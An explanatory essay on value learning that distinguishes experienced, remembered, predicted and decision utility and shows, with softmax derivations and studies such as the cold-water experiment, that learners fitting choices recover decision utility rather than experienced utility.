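# Which Kind of Utility Can Be Identified from Choices in Value Learning

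## What are the five kinds of utility, and how do machines infer values from choices?

Value learning is the part of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from evidence about them and acts on the result. Engineers use it when nobody can write the goal down. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) contrasts chess, where the goal is a simple number (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, -1 for a loss), with cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, which have no ready-made number.

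Value-learning systems get most of their evidence from choices, such as a driver taking one road over another or a user preferring one chatbot answer to another. The system looks for a score that would make those choices sensible. That score could measure how much people enjoy what they choose, how much they expect to enjoy it, how much they remember enjoying it, or whatever led them to choose it. The word "utility" has been used for all of these.

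### Five meanings of one word

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain. Economists later changed its meaning to the weight an outcome has in decisions, which they infer from choices and then use to explain choices. In *Back to Bentham?* (1997), the psychologist Kahneman and the decision theorists Wakker and Sarin argued for separating the two meanings again and measuring both. Their vocabulary, slightly adapted, distinguishes five kinds of utility, which can be illustrated by a woman who goes on a week's walking holiday.

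- *Instant utility* is how good or bad a moment feels while it is happening. It is low on the wet third morning and high at the summit.
- *Experienced utility* (E) is the total of instant utility over an episode, here the whole week.
- *Remembered utility* (M) is her overall evaluation of the episode after it has ended, for instance when a friend asks how the holiday went.
- *Predicted utility* (P) is her belief, before the episode, about how it will feel.
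- *Decision utility* (D) is the weight an option carries in choice, whatever gives it that weight. Expected enjoyment may supply the weight when she decides whether to book again, but so may habit or a promise to her sister.

The 1997 paper calls E "total utility" and uses "experienced utility" for the whole family of measures of how things feel.

If the walker forecasts accurately, remembers accurately and cares only about how her weeks feel, D will rank her options just as E does, and her choices will reveal which holidays she enjoys most. Economists long relied on a similar assumption. Kahneman and colleagues report two standard arguments for leaving experience out of economics. The first is that experience can't be observed. The second is that economists don't need to observe it, because rational people who want good experiences will choose them. Anyone who treats a value learner's inferred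 scores as a measure of how well people's lives feel relies on the second argument, usually without stating it. Memory alone gives reason to doubt that argument, since M depends heavily on an episode's most intense moment and its end, and hardly at all on its length.

In the clearest counterexample, which is invented, a patient with unusually profound amnesia has two toasters. The right-hand one works normally. The left-hand one gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast, and he gasps and jerks his hand away, which shows that it hurts. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he does not anticipate another, and he is indifferent between the toasters. D and P are equal for the two toasters, but E differs by one painful shock per breakfast. The pain recurs for as long as he keeps using the left-hand toaster, but it never affects his choice.

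### Adding up the moments

The definition of E calls for a way to turn a stream of moments into a total. Kahneman and colleagues use the time integral. If $u(t)$ is instant utility at time $t$, with zero for a moment that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, then an episode of length $T$ has

$$E = \int_0^T u(t)\,dt.$$

Ten minutes of discomfort at -2 per minute add up to -20. Five more minutes at -1 per minute bring the total to -25. The extra minutes are milder but still unpleasant, so they make the episode worse.

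The rule is derived from three conditions that are meant to be hard to reject. Adding a neutral stretch to an episode leaves its total utility unchanged. Raising instant utility at any moment never lowers the total. Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole. Given some technical assumptions, these conditions provably hold exactly when total utility ranks episodes by the integral of some non-decreasing function of instant utility that maps zero to zero. The function is needed because the scale of instant utility may only rank moments, without measuring how far apart they are. When differences on the scale are also meaningful, total utility ranks episodes by the integral of instant utility itself.

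The third condition looks the most vulnerable. Whether a strenuous afternoon walk is better than an afternoon with a book depends on whether one spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer, so it seems impossible to value the afternoon on its own. Kahneman and colleagues answer that the condition applies to feelings, not activities. The walk feels worse to the tennis player than to the office worker, so its lower instant utility already reflects the morning's exertion. This answer preserves the condition but requires the measure of instant utility to capture every such interaction.

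The rule is also neutral about time. The order of moments within an episode makes no difference; only the amount of time spent at each level counts. An hour of a given feeling counts the same this year as in ten years. Many economists consider it rational to discount the future, and Kahneman and colleagues grant that immediate outcomes carry more weight for someone making a decision, but they reply that total utility is not tied to any particular date of evaluation. D and E can therefore differ without any error of memory or forecasting. A person who knows exactly how an indulgence will feel now and what harm it will do later may still choose it because the harm is far off.

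None of this makes E the right thing to maximise. Kahneman and colleagues restrict their analysis to cases where "a separate value judgment" has picked out experience as a relevant criterion, and they say that such cases do not cover all human outcomes. In *Back to Kahneman*, Read (2024) suggests that this judgment might require that the measurement captures everything relevant in the experience and that the episode is independent of the rest of the person's life. Even when both conditions hold, some cases are difficult. The van Gogh of legend, for example, might have preferred his miserable years of work to a happier and unremarkable life. According to *Happiness fast and slow* (2024), Kahneman himself came to put more weight on life satisfaction, meaning how satisfied people say they are, on reflection, with their life as a whole. This is closer in kind to M than to E. Which quantity a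 machine ought to serve is therefore a separate question from which quantity it can recover from its data, and the second question has an answer even if people disagree about the first.

### From choices to scores

Machine-learning researchers usually describe a decision problem with a few standard parts. A *state* is the situation the person is in, such as a driver's position and the traffic around it. An *action* is something the person can do there. A *reward function* $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to taking action $a$ in state $s$. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The description also includes the probabilities of moving from one state to the next and a discount factor between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that arrive later.

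In ordinary reinforcement learning the reward function is known and the machine searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Value learning runs the other way, from behaviour to reward. For that a learner needs a *choice model*, an assumption about how a person's rewards and beliefs turn into choices. Strict maximisation will not do as a choice model for real data, because people in what looks like the same situation choose differently on different days, and a strict maximiser never would (ties aside). The usual remedy is the *softmax* rule, which economists call the multinomial logit:

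$$\Pr(a) = \frac{\exp(b\,D(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(b\,D(a'))}.$$

Options with higher decision utility are more likely choices, and the number $b$ sets how sharply. At $b = 0$ the person picks at random; as $b$ grows, the best option wins almost every time. Dividing top and bottom by $\exp(b\,D(A))$ produces the form for two options:

$$\Pr(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-b[D(A) - D(B)])}.$$

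Suppose $D(A) = 3$, $D(B) = 2$ and $b = 1$. The difference in D is 1, so the person picks A with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 73%. With $b = 2$ the probability would be 88%. A learner works backwards from the choices. If the person chooses A 73 times in 100, the learner takes the logarithm of the odds, $\ln(73/27) \approx 0.99$, and infers that $b$ times the difference in D is about 1. For the amnesic patient the difference is zero, so the rule predicts an even split between the toasters whatever the value of $b$.

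When a choice has later consequences, D is a Q-value, the reinforcement-learning term for the action's immediate reward plus the discounted value of everything the person expects to follow from it. D therefore depends on the person's beliefs about the future. Two drivers with the same tastes will choose different roads if one of them wrongly expects a traffic jam.

### Three uses of the rule

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from a sequence of observed actions. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, where they noted that many different reward functions can fit the same behaviour. In a widely used version, the algorithm starts with an estimated weight for each feature of a journey, computes the softmax policy that follows from those weights, and compares the journeys this policy would produce with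 real ones. If real drivers cover fewer hilly miles than simulated ones, the algorithm lowers the reward for hills, and it repeats the process until the simulated and real journeys match. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe to be the largest published application, a model of route preferences for Google Maps with 360 million parameters, which researchers fitted to 110 million trips. Its recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. The model captures how drivers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. In the terms above, its weight on scenery is a component of D, because trip records show which routes drivers took but not whether they enjoyed the view.

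*Preference learning* infers a reward function from comparisons or ratings of options. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of a machine playing Atari games or controlling a simulated robot, and asked which clip was better. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes how they collected comparisons of the machine's recent behaviour, fitted a reward function to them with the two-option softmax, trained the machine on that reward function, and then repeated these steps.

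This combination of preference learning and reinforcement learning is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), and developers have used it widely to train chatbots. A language model produces two answers to a prompt, and a person marks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the softmax of the difference in scores predicts the person's choice. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, under a constraint that, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, keeps it from changing too much from the original model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the reward model is a binary logit, which economists also fit to shopping data, and that it approximates human preferences rather than the true reward, which nobody observes.

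All three methods fit D, but what feeds into D depends on the circumstances of the choice. *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization* (Hui, 2012) notes that most methods for eliciting people's utilities ask about hypothetical scenarios, and so collect predicted utility. A person who has already lived through both options can rely on memory instead. The softmax formula is the same in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish choices based on prediction from those based on memory. The formula itself is also open to question. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (AIhub, 2023) observes that the three standard choice models in IRL all amount to assuming that people are optimal apart from some noise, which will be wrong in most real situations.

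### What "identified" means

A quantity is *identified* when, under the stated assumptions, only one value of it could have produced the data. If a quantity is not identified, a learner could not determine it even from unlimited data of the same kind.

Under the softmax rule, adding 10 to both $D(A)$ and $D(B)$ doesn't change their difference, so it doesn't change any choice probability. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that for reward models, choices typically determine utilities only up to an arbitrary shift, while the differences are meaningful. Choices don't determine the scale either, since a difference of 1 with $b = 1$ predicts the same 73% choice probability as a difference of 0.5 with $b = 2$. These ambiguities are mostly harmless for a learner that only has to predict choices among the same options.

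Other gaps concern the mental process behind a choice. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that two different accounts of this process lead to the same softmax probabilities. In the economists' account, people always take the option that is best for them at that moment, but the best option changes with passing tastes that the observer cannot see. In the machine-learning account, tastes hold steady and people randomise on purpose because a spread of choices has some value of its own. When the scales match, no record of states and actions can distinguish the two accounts. Rawat and Rust find the second odd as a description of people, since it is unclear why anyone would care how random their own behaviour is. Their objection is reasonable, but it rests on something other than the choices.

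The toaster example shows the same problem for experience. Either both toasters are harmless and the patient has no reason to prefer one, or the left one hurts him every time and he forgets. Both accounts predict that he will choose each toaster equally often, even over ten thousand breakfasts. His choices therefore identify the difference in D as zero but do not identify the difference in E. A learner can identify the difference in E by assuming that people choose what feels best, so that D and E coincide. It would then infer that the difference in E is also zero, and if the left toaster does hurt the patient, he would keep getting shocked.

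## How far do memories and forecasts depart from the experience itself?

The patient with two toasters forgets his pain completely. Most people remember something, but their remembered utility (M) and predicted utility (P) may differ from what they felt at the time. To measure the difference, psychologists record instant utility during an episode and compare it with what the same people say afterwards or said beforehand.

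Remembered utility (M) can depart from experienced utility (E) because memory gives some moments too much weight or gives duration too little. The early studies found both errors. Later research has weakened the evidence that peaks and endings dominate memory, but the evidence for duration neglect remains nearly intact.

### Film clips and colonoscopies

In 1993 Fredrickson and Kahneman showed people sixteen short films without plots. Half were pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and half were unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each film had a short version of about 45 seconds and a long version of about 120 seconds, and each person saw some films short and others long. While watching, people moved a sliding knob to show how good or bad they felt. After each film they rated how much pleasure or displeasure they had felt overall.

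Kahneman and colleagues report that the average of the most intense moment and the end predicted remembered utility well, with correlations of .77 for pleasant films and .69 for unpleasant ones (1 would be perfect prediction and 0 none). Duration added almost nothing beyond this peak-end average. Its correlations with remembered utility, after controlling for that average, were .06 and -.02.

Participants might have taken "overall" to mean the worst or best moment, and if so, ignoring duration would not be a mistake. A second study therefore asked 96 people to help choose clips for a videotape that others would watch. For the unpleasant clips, they were told to minimize the viewers' overall unpleasantness. Length clearly matters for that purpose, but it had little effect on the rankings. This small effect came from changes in feeling during the longer clips, and it was even smaller when people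 ranked the clips from memory.

A study of colonoscopy patients at a Toronto hospital found the same pattern outside the laboratory. Patients reported their discomfort every 60 seconds and later rated the total amount of pain. The overall rating correlated .67 with the peak-end average but only .03 with duration, even though the procedures varied widely in length (mean 23 minutes, standard deviation 13). On average, a patient whose examination took 36 minutes remembered it as hardly worse than one whose examination took 10.

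Reporting pain every minute might itself have fixed certain moments in memory, so the researchers excused 53 patients from reporting and had an observer estimate their discomfort instead. The observer's peak-end average still correlated .71 with the patients' later evaluations. The physicians neglected duration too, since their judgments of whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic were almost unrelated to how long the procedure had lasted (.05).

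Kahneman and colleagues suggest that these results arise because people build a representative moment out of a few vivid ones and judge the whole episode by it. That moment leaves out how long the episode lasted, even when people know its length accurately. People still agree, when asked directly, that a longer pain is worse.

### A gentler ending

If endings shape memory, a doctor could improve a patient's memory of a procedure by adding a mild final stretch. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) tested this on 682 patients. For a randomly chosen half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Patients did not know their group, and staff learned it only at the final stage of the examination, so it could not have affected how staff handled the earlier stages.

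Patients in the extended group felt less pain in the final minutes (1.7 against 2.5 on a ten-point scale), while peak pain was almost identical in the two groups. Afterwards they rated their total discomfort at 4.4 out of 10, against 4.9 in the other group. They were also less likely to rank the colonoscopy as the worst of eight unpleasant experiences (8.3% against 14.0%).

The extended procedures took only about a minute longer on average. Multiplying each group's average pain by its average duration gives about 97 pain-minutes for the extended group and 99 for the other, so the groups suffered roughly the same total pain but remembered it differently. The trial is good evidence that changing the ending changes M, though only by half a point on the ten-point scale, or about a fifth of a standard deviation.

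The effect on behaviour is less certain. Over a median of 5.3 years, 53% of the extended group and 48% of the other group returned for another colonoscopy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It became statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and any abnormal findings. The adjusted odds of returning were 41% higher in the extended group (95% confidence interval 2% to 96%). Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, describes return rates as significantly higher without mentioning the adjustment.

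Across both groups, patients' memories of the colonoscopy predicted whether they returned. Of those who ranked it as the worst experience on the list, 45% came back, compared with 64% of those who ranked it as the least bad. None of the measures of pain recorded during the procedure significantly predicted returning.

In the same trial, average pain was the best single predictor of memory, which fits the peak-end rule less well. It correlated .56 with patients' overall ratings, compared with .44 for peak pain and .33 for pain in the final three minutes. Duration was again the worst predictor, at .10. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier .67, which was for the peak and end combined.

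### Peaks and endings against the average

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled 174 effect sizes from research on the peak-end rule. The peak and end of an episode together correlated .58 with people's later evaluations of it (95% confidence interval .49 to .66), a large effect by the standards of psychology. This effect was stronger than those of the episode's beginning, its least intense part or its trend over time, but comparable to that of the episode's average. Duration had essentially no effect.

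It is hard to tell whether people rely on peaks and endings or on something closer to an average, because the measures are correlated. A week with a wonderful best day is usually a good week. We would therefore expect M to correlate highly with the peak-end average even if memory were a fair, slightly noisy average of everything that happened. To show that peaks and endings have too much influence, a study has to find that they predict M after controlling for the overall average.

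In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) compared momentary and retrospective reports of everyday happiness. For four weeks, 1,889 people in Germany and Poland rated how happy they felt in short surveys several times a day, giving 131,575 ratings. At the end, they answered one or, in many cases, two of three kinds of retrospective question. The table shows how much of the variation between people's retrospective answers the momentary ratings could explain.

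| Retrospective question | Average rating alone | Average, happiest moment and last moment |
|---|---|---|
| "In general, I feel happy" | 45.7% | 48.1% |
| "Over the past 4 weeks, I felt happy" | 34.2% | 34.9% |
| What was your average answer over the four weeks? | 54.9% | 55.1% |

Peaks and endings added at most 2.4 percentage points. They mattered most when people were asked about their happiness in general. That question isn't strictly about the four weeks, so people who gave extra weight to their best moment weren't necessarily misremembering. When people were asked for the average, neither the happiest nor the last moment had a significant effect. But Scharbert and colleagues also tried the best and last day and the best and last week, and 10 of their 18 tests of peaks and endings were significant.

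A different distortion was larger. People remembered the four weeks as happier than their momentary ratings had been, by about a third of a standard deviation, and also as more anxious, by between 0.7 and 1.2 standard deviations depending on the question. In *How was your day?*, Neubauer et al. (2020) found that people also exaggerated negative feelings when they looked back over a single day, though older people did so less. Ratings at the end of the day otherwise agreed fairly well with those collected during it, with small biases towards the worst and most recent negative feelings.

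The peak-end rule may work best for episodes like those in psychologists' first tests of it, which were short and uniform and gave people nothing to do. In *From Experience to Memory*, Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019) used a more varied episode, a virtual-reality film in which the viewer is an android newly woken by two delighted scientists, one of whom later kills the other and switches the viewer off. Forty students retold the film, rated how they had felt in each part, and rated the whole experience both immediately and a week later. Averages over the whole film predicted the overall ratings better than peaks and endings did. The sample was small, but research on whole days is consistent with this result. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes a study of three national samples in which people's average feeling, weighted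 by duration, best predicted how they evaluated a day, and they largely ignored how it ended.

The rule also weakens over time. Strijbosch and colleagues cite a study of holidays in which peaks and endings predicted people's evaluations the day after they got home and three weeks later, but not at seven weeks. Even where endings predict memory, their position may not be the reason. *Questioning end effect* replicated the usual findings but attributed them to other processes, and concluded that people do not give a moment extra weight simply because it comes last.

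### Why duration matters more

Duration neglect has held up better in this research. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, a study of demanding mental work, the average, peak and end of people's discomfort each helped predict how much total discomfort they remembered, but the actual total, summed from their ratings during the task, did not.

The main exception to duration neglect concerns the length of an episode's parts rather than its total length. Li and Lapate (2022) showed people sequences of pleasant and unpleasant items that lasted different amounts of time, and found a peak-end effect but no duration neglect. This is consistent with the studies of whole days, where hours of one feeling counted for more than minutes of another. People may well notice that most of a day was pleasant but fail to register that two good days contain twice as much pleasure as one.

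Ignoring duration makes M depart from E more than any extra weight on the ending does. Suppose memory were a perfect average of instant utility, so that $M = E/T$ for an episode of length $T$. M would then rank episodes of equal length exactly as E does, but it could misrank episodes of different lengths. If two dental treatments cause steady discomfort of -3 per minute, one for 10 minutes and the other for 40, their totals are -30 and -120, but M is -3 for both. A third treatment at -4 per minute for 10 minutes totals -40, yet the patient would remember it as the worst of the three. This error occurs without any extra weight on the peak or ending, so the evidence that memory follows the average does not remove it.

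Remembering an event is also an experience. Huber, Lynch and colleagues (1997) point out in *Thinking About Values in Prospect and Retrospect* that much of the value of a wedding or a graduation lies in the years of remembering it. Someone who plans a wedding around one unforgettable moment may still be maximising E, if E includes the pleasure of looking back. Whether M departs from E here depends partly on where one decides the episode ends.

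### Forecasting a feeling

Unlike a memory, a forecast has to account for how the person will have changed by the time the outcome arrives. In 1992, Kahneman and Snell studied such changes in two experiments in which people consumed the same thing repeatedly over a week. According to a summary by Kahneman and colleagues, participants could not predict how their own taste for ice cream, low-fat yogurt or music would change. The experiences were ordinary, but participants struggled to foresee the effect of repetition. People's general beliefs about this effect are also poor. For example, few know how much mere familiarity increases liking.

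People typically expect larger events to produce stronger or longer-lasting feelings than they do. In a 1998 study by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, assistant professors predicted that they would be much happier in the years after a tenure decision if they got the permanent post than if they didn't. Former assistant professors reported similar happiness whichever way the decision had gone. Kahneman and colleagues mention the surprising finding that paraplegics are not always miserable and lottery winners are not particularly happy. They suggest that people judge a long-lasting state by imagining the transition into it, such as becoming paraplegic, which is a catastrophe but takes up a small part of the life that follows.

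The same process occurs on a smaller scale with consumer purchases. In an example from Huber and colleagues, a cappuccino machine delights its owner at first but later comes to seem ordinary. Buyers can't easily allow for this adaptation because it hasn't happened yet. Huber and colleagues expect the error to be largest when a purchase produces a steady stream of similar outcomes, as a house or a dishwasher does, and smaller when something keeps reminding people of the alternative.

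Levine and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, objected that the wording of the questions produces part of this apparent overprediction. A researcher might ask voters how happy they will be if their candidate loses, then ask after the election how happy they are in general, without mentioning the election. The voters may have taken the first question to be about their feelings towards the defeat and the second to be about their lives as a whole. When Levine and colleagues asked people to predict and then report their feelings specifically about an election or an exam grade, the forecasts of intensity were accurate. Clarifying what "in general" meant also reduced the error.

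Wilson and Gilbert (2013) replied, in *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well*, that people also overpredict their feelings in studies without this ambiguity. Question wording probably inflates some of the published errors, so their size is uncertain. But the objection does less to defend forecasts as a guide to E, because E counts everything a person feels, whatever the cause. Huber and colleagues describe a couple choosing between theatre seats. If asked during the play whether they are glad they paid extra to sit close, they will probably say yes. If nobody asks, they may be so preoccupied with a problem at work or at home that the seats hardly affect their evening. The couple could forecast their answer perfectly and still overestimate how much the better seats would add to their evening.

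### When forecasts are good

People can still predict some of what they will enjoy. Kahneman and Thaler (2006), in *Utility Maximization and Experienced Utility*, treat a familiar outcome that follows immediately as the easy case, as when someone orders their usual lunch just before eating it. They expect errors when people choose in one emotional or bodily state and experience the outcome in another, when the choice draws attention to features people will later ignore, when people rely on a distorted memory of a past episode, or when they have to foresee how they will adapt to new circumstances.

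Ordering too much food when hungry is an error of differing states and a standard example of projection bias. Forecasts (P) can also rely on distorted memories (M), so the two are not independent. If a patient can predict the next colonoscopy only from the memory of the last one, any neglect of duration in M will carry over into P.

Huber and colleagues likewise think people are best at predicting how one experience will affect the next when they make the same decision repeatedly, and worse with novel experiences, though they note that the evidence comes largely from hypothetical events. The yogurt study also suggests that familiarity has limits, since people who know how something tastes today may not know how it will taste after a week of eating it.

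### Learning to forecast

People's forecasts of their feelings should improve with repetition if they notice their errors. Someone who expects to enjoy parties but repeatedly goes home miserable should eventually expect to enjoy them less. *Trial-by-trial learning signatures in self-reported affect that require introspection* (2025) tested whether this happens, using existing data from 4,607 people and four new experiments with 1,806 more. Participants made social choices, such as whether to give money to someone or steal it. They predicted how they would feel and then reported how they felt. The gap between the two is an *affective prediction error*.

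These errors shrank over repeated rounds. But in the first new experiment, some participants had already practised the task without reporting their feelings, and this practice did not produce the same improvement. People seem to have needed to stop and ask themselves how they felt, as well as experience the outcomes.

The second experiment counts against the explanation that people simply reported feeling as they had predicted. When the researchers forced participants to change their choices, prediction errors rose, which would not have happened if participants had been copying their forecasts into their reports. The improvement also carried over from stealing money to giving it, and from ratings of pride or guilt to ratings of how good or bad people felt. Participants seem to have learned about their own feelings, at least within similar tasks. It is much less clear whether this learning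 extends to choosing a job or a house, because people rarely make those choices and the results take years to arrive.

These experiments used participants' reports to measure learning, but making the reports apparently also helped participants learn. People who are never asked how they feel may therefore learn more slowly. The learning also did not show up clearly in what participants chose. The size of their prediction errors was often related to their social choices, but the decline in those errors over time was not, so someone who watched only the choices would have had little sign that the forecasts were improving.

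## What does a learner recover when people choose by memory or forecast?

A learner that fits the softmax rule to someone's choices recovers differences in decision utility (D), regardless of what produced those differences. This follows from the rule, so it holds both for a person with a perfect memory and for the patient with two toasters.

### Why the fit returns D

Suppose a person faces the same two options, A and B, $n$ times and picks A $k$ times. Write $\Delta D$ for $D(A) - D(B)$. Under the softmax rule, the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B is $\exp(b\,\Delta D)$, so

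$$\ln\frac{\Pr(A)}{\Pr(B)} = b\,\Delta D.$$

The learner can't see D. It gives each option a score and looks for the difference in scores, $\Delta r$, that makes the observed choices most probable. With $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, the logarithm of that probability is

$$L(\Delta r) = k\ln\sigma(\Delta r) + (n-k)\ln\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta r)\bigr).$$

The slope of this curve is $k - n\,\sigma(\Delta r)$, which reaches zero when $\sigma(\Delta r) = k/n$. The best-fitting difference is therefore

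$$\widehat{\Delta r} = \ln\frac{k}{n-k}.$$

As $n$ grows, $k/n$ approaches the true probability of choosing A, and the fitted difference approaches $b\,\Delta D$. Experienced utility (E), remembered utility (M) and predicted utility (P) do not appear in the derivation and affect the fitted difference only through their influence on D.

Statistical guarantees for such estimates depend on what counts as a mistake. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) gives conditions under which estimates from noisy choices converge on a person's true utility function. The person may err at random but must choose the preferred option more often than the other. If "preferred" means "higher in E", a faulty memory can break this condition by leading the person to pick the worse experience most of the time. More data would then make the learner more confident in the wrong ranking.

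### What D stands for

If the walker from the first section chooses between two countries she has never visited, she has no memories of either and can rely only on how she expects each trip to feel. If she cares only about feelings, D is P on some scale, and the learner recovers $b[P(A) - P(B)]$. If she overestimates how long the delight of a new place will last, the learner's score includes the same overestimate.

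When a person chooses which of two past holidays to repeat by how she remembers them, her decision utility is her remembered utility. Kahneman and colleagues (1997) argue that remembered utility is the only kind people can learn to maximise from personal experience. She may use her memories to forecast next year's trip, but her predicted utility then copies her remembered utility, so the learner still recovers remembered utility.

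People may form M during an experience rather than by searching their memory when they choose. Mason, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs between remembering and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation*, showed people sequences of seven numbers standing for sums of money, then asked them to bid for each sequence and recall its numbers. The average of all the numbers shown helped explain most participants' bids, which suggests they had kept a running average. Only a few seemed to rely on recalled numbers alone. Every sequence had the same length and was worth its average, so the experiment could not test whether people neglect duration.

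Often D also contains things other than feelings, such as duty or a sense of who one is. A simple version is

$$D(a) = w_P P(a) + w_M M(a) + S(a),$$

where the weights $w_P$ and $w_M$ say how much forecasts and memories count and $S(a)$ stands for everything else. Suppose the walker expects a beach holiday to be better than a walking holiday by 2 units, but a promise to her sister adds 3 units to the walking holiday. The difference in D is then 1 in favour of walking, and with $b = 1$ she chooses it 73% of the time. A learner that treats its scores as expected enjoyment would conclude that she expects to enjoy walking more, which is the opposite of the truth. She has made no mistake of any kind.

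People who compare clips of a machine's behaviour also mix several considerations. Learners usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) reports that the values of a clip's starting and ending situations influenced people's preferences independently of that total. A learner that considered only the total did worse than acting at random before the researchers collected extra data to help it. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, warn that people may also judge a clip by what they expect to happen next, or by something that nearly happened. D can therefore include a forecast even when people have watched the whole clip.

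### The cold-water experiment

In a well-known experiment, D agreed with M and conflicted with E. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students to hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, one hand stayed in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, the other hand did the same, then stayed in for another 30 seconds while the researchers, without telling the students, warmed the water to about 15°C. Half the students had the short trial first. Throughout both trials, they turned a dial to show their discomfort, from 0 for no pain to 14 for intolerable pain.

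The students expected a third trial, and the researchers let them choose which of the first two to repeat. Of the 32 students, 22 (69%) picked the long one, though the short one would have minimised their pain. The preference was strongest among the 21 students whose pain fell by at least two points during the extra half-minute, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4. The table applies the formula above to show what a learner would infer from each group's choices.

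| Group | Chose the long trial | Fitted log-odds for the long trial |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 22 of 32 | 0.79 |
| Pain fell by two points or more | 17 of 21 | 1.45 |
| Pain fell little or not at all | 5 of 11 | -0.18 |
| Replication without the dial | 24 of 37 | 0.61 |

The figure of 1.45 is $\ln(17/4)$, calculated as if one person had chosen 21 times, although the data are single choices from 21 people. This assumes that everyone had the same $b\,\Delta D$, that the softmax rule holds, and that nothing else favoured one trial. The researchers found no effect of the order of the trials or of which hand went in first. With so few people, the estimate is imprecise, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.5.

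The difference in E comes from the dial. If pain fell in a straight line from 8.5 to 4.4, it averaged 6.45 over the extra 30 seconds, and the long trial added

$$\frac{8.5 + 4.4}{2}\times 30 \approx 194$$

pain-unit-seconds. This calculation takes the dial as a measure of instant utility with equal steps and a true zero, counts every second equally, and assumes that the first minute hurt as much in both trials. The last assumption is well supported, since the average readings at 60 seconds were 8.44 and 8.34 for the whole group. The straight line matters less than it might seem. As long as pain stayed between 4.4 and 8.5, the extra total was between 132 and 255. For the long trial to be worse, the extra seconds only had to hurt.

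The learner thus gives the long trial a score 1.45 higher, although it contains about 194 more units of pain. The choices make sense if students relied on their memory of the pain. If the worst moment came at the end of the first minute, the average of peak and end pain was 8.5 for the short trial and 6.45 for the long one. Students' choices correlated .80 with their judgments of which trial had caused more discomfort overall, and .16 with their judgments of which had lasted longer. They gave these judgments after choosing, so some may have adjusted them to fit the choice. But one student was heard to mutter that the choice "doesn't seem to make much sense", and on average students judged the lengths correctly, even though length was a reason against the trial most of them had chosen.

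In choosing the long trial, the students seem to have trusted the memories they already had. Kahneman and colleagues found nothing in the students' comments to suggest that they were accepting extra pain for the sake of a better memory. The more pleasant ending doesn't justify the choice either. The 1997 paper reports that students felt more relief after the short trial, so counting the minutes afterwards would widen the gap in E.

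The same pattern appeared with unpleasant noise. In a later study described in the 1997 paper, people heard ten seconds of a sound at 78 decibels, and the same ten seconds followed by four more at 66 decibels. They tended to choose to repeat the longer version, even though they had heard the two back to back. The preference did not change over ten decisions, so a learner could not count on people correcting it with a little practice.

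### How the error spreads

If a learner scored each option separately, the mistake would affect only cold-water trials. But most learners score options by their features so that they can generalise to new cases. Suppose a learner's only feature is seconds of exposure. The long trial lasts 30 seconds longer and scores 1.45 higher, so the learner gives each second a reward of about 0.048.

The learner would then predict that people prefer two minutes at a steady 14°C to one minute with a probability of about 95% (log-odds of 2.9). Given a choice between six minutes and one, it would predict that only about one person in two million chooses one. Nothing in the experiment supports these predictions. All the students took their hands out promptly when they were allowed to, and Kahneman and colleagues doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after the first minute would have stayed in the water. If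 the same feature also described dental treatment or waiting on hold, the learner would assign positive reward to extra seconds of those too.

Finer features limit the damage but don't remove it. The system built by Bewley and Lecue divides the possible situations into categories, counts the time spent in each, and adds up reward for time spent. Suppose that a learner of this general kind looks at a 90-second window. The short trial then consists of 60 seconds at 14°C and 30 seconds with a dry hand, and the long trial of 60 seconds at 14°C and 30 in slightly warmer water. The 60 seconds cancel, which leaves

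$$30\,(r_{\text{warmer}} - r_{\text{dry}}) = 1.45.$$

The learner infers that slightly less painful water is better than no water, but it learns nothing about water at 14°C. A system acting on these rewards would put a dry hand back into the slightly less painful water.

Another learner might use the level of pain at the end as its feature. The ending of the long trial was 4.1 points milder, so each point would be worth about 0.35. This learner would avoid the absurd predictions about long exposures and might predict well which experiences people repeat. But if it planned treatments to maximise its score, it would add mild pain to the end of every painful procedure, which would make E worse even though its predictions of D were correct.

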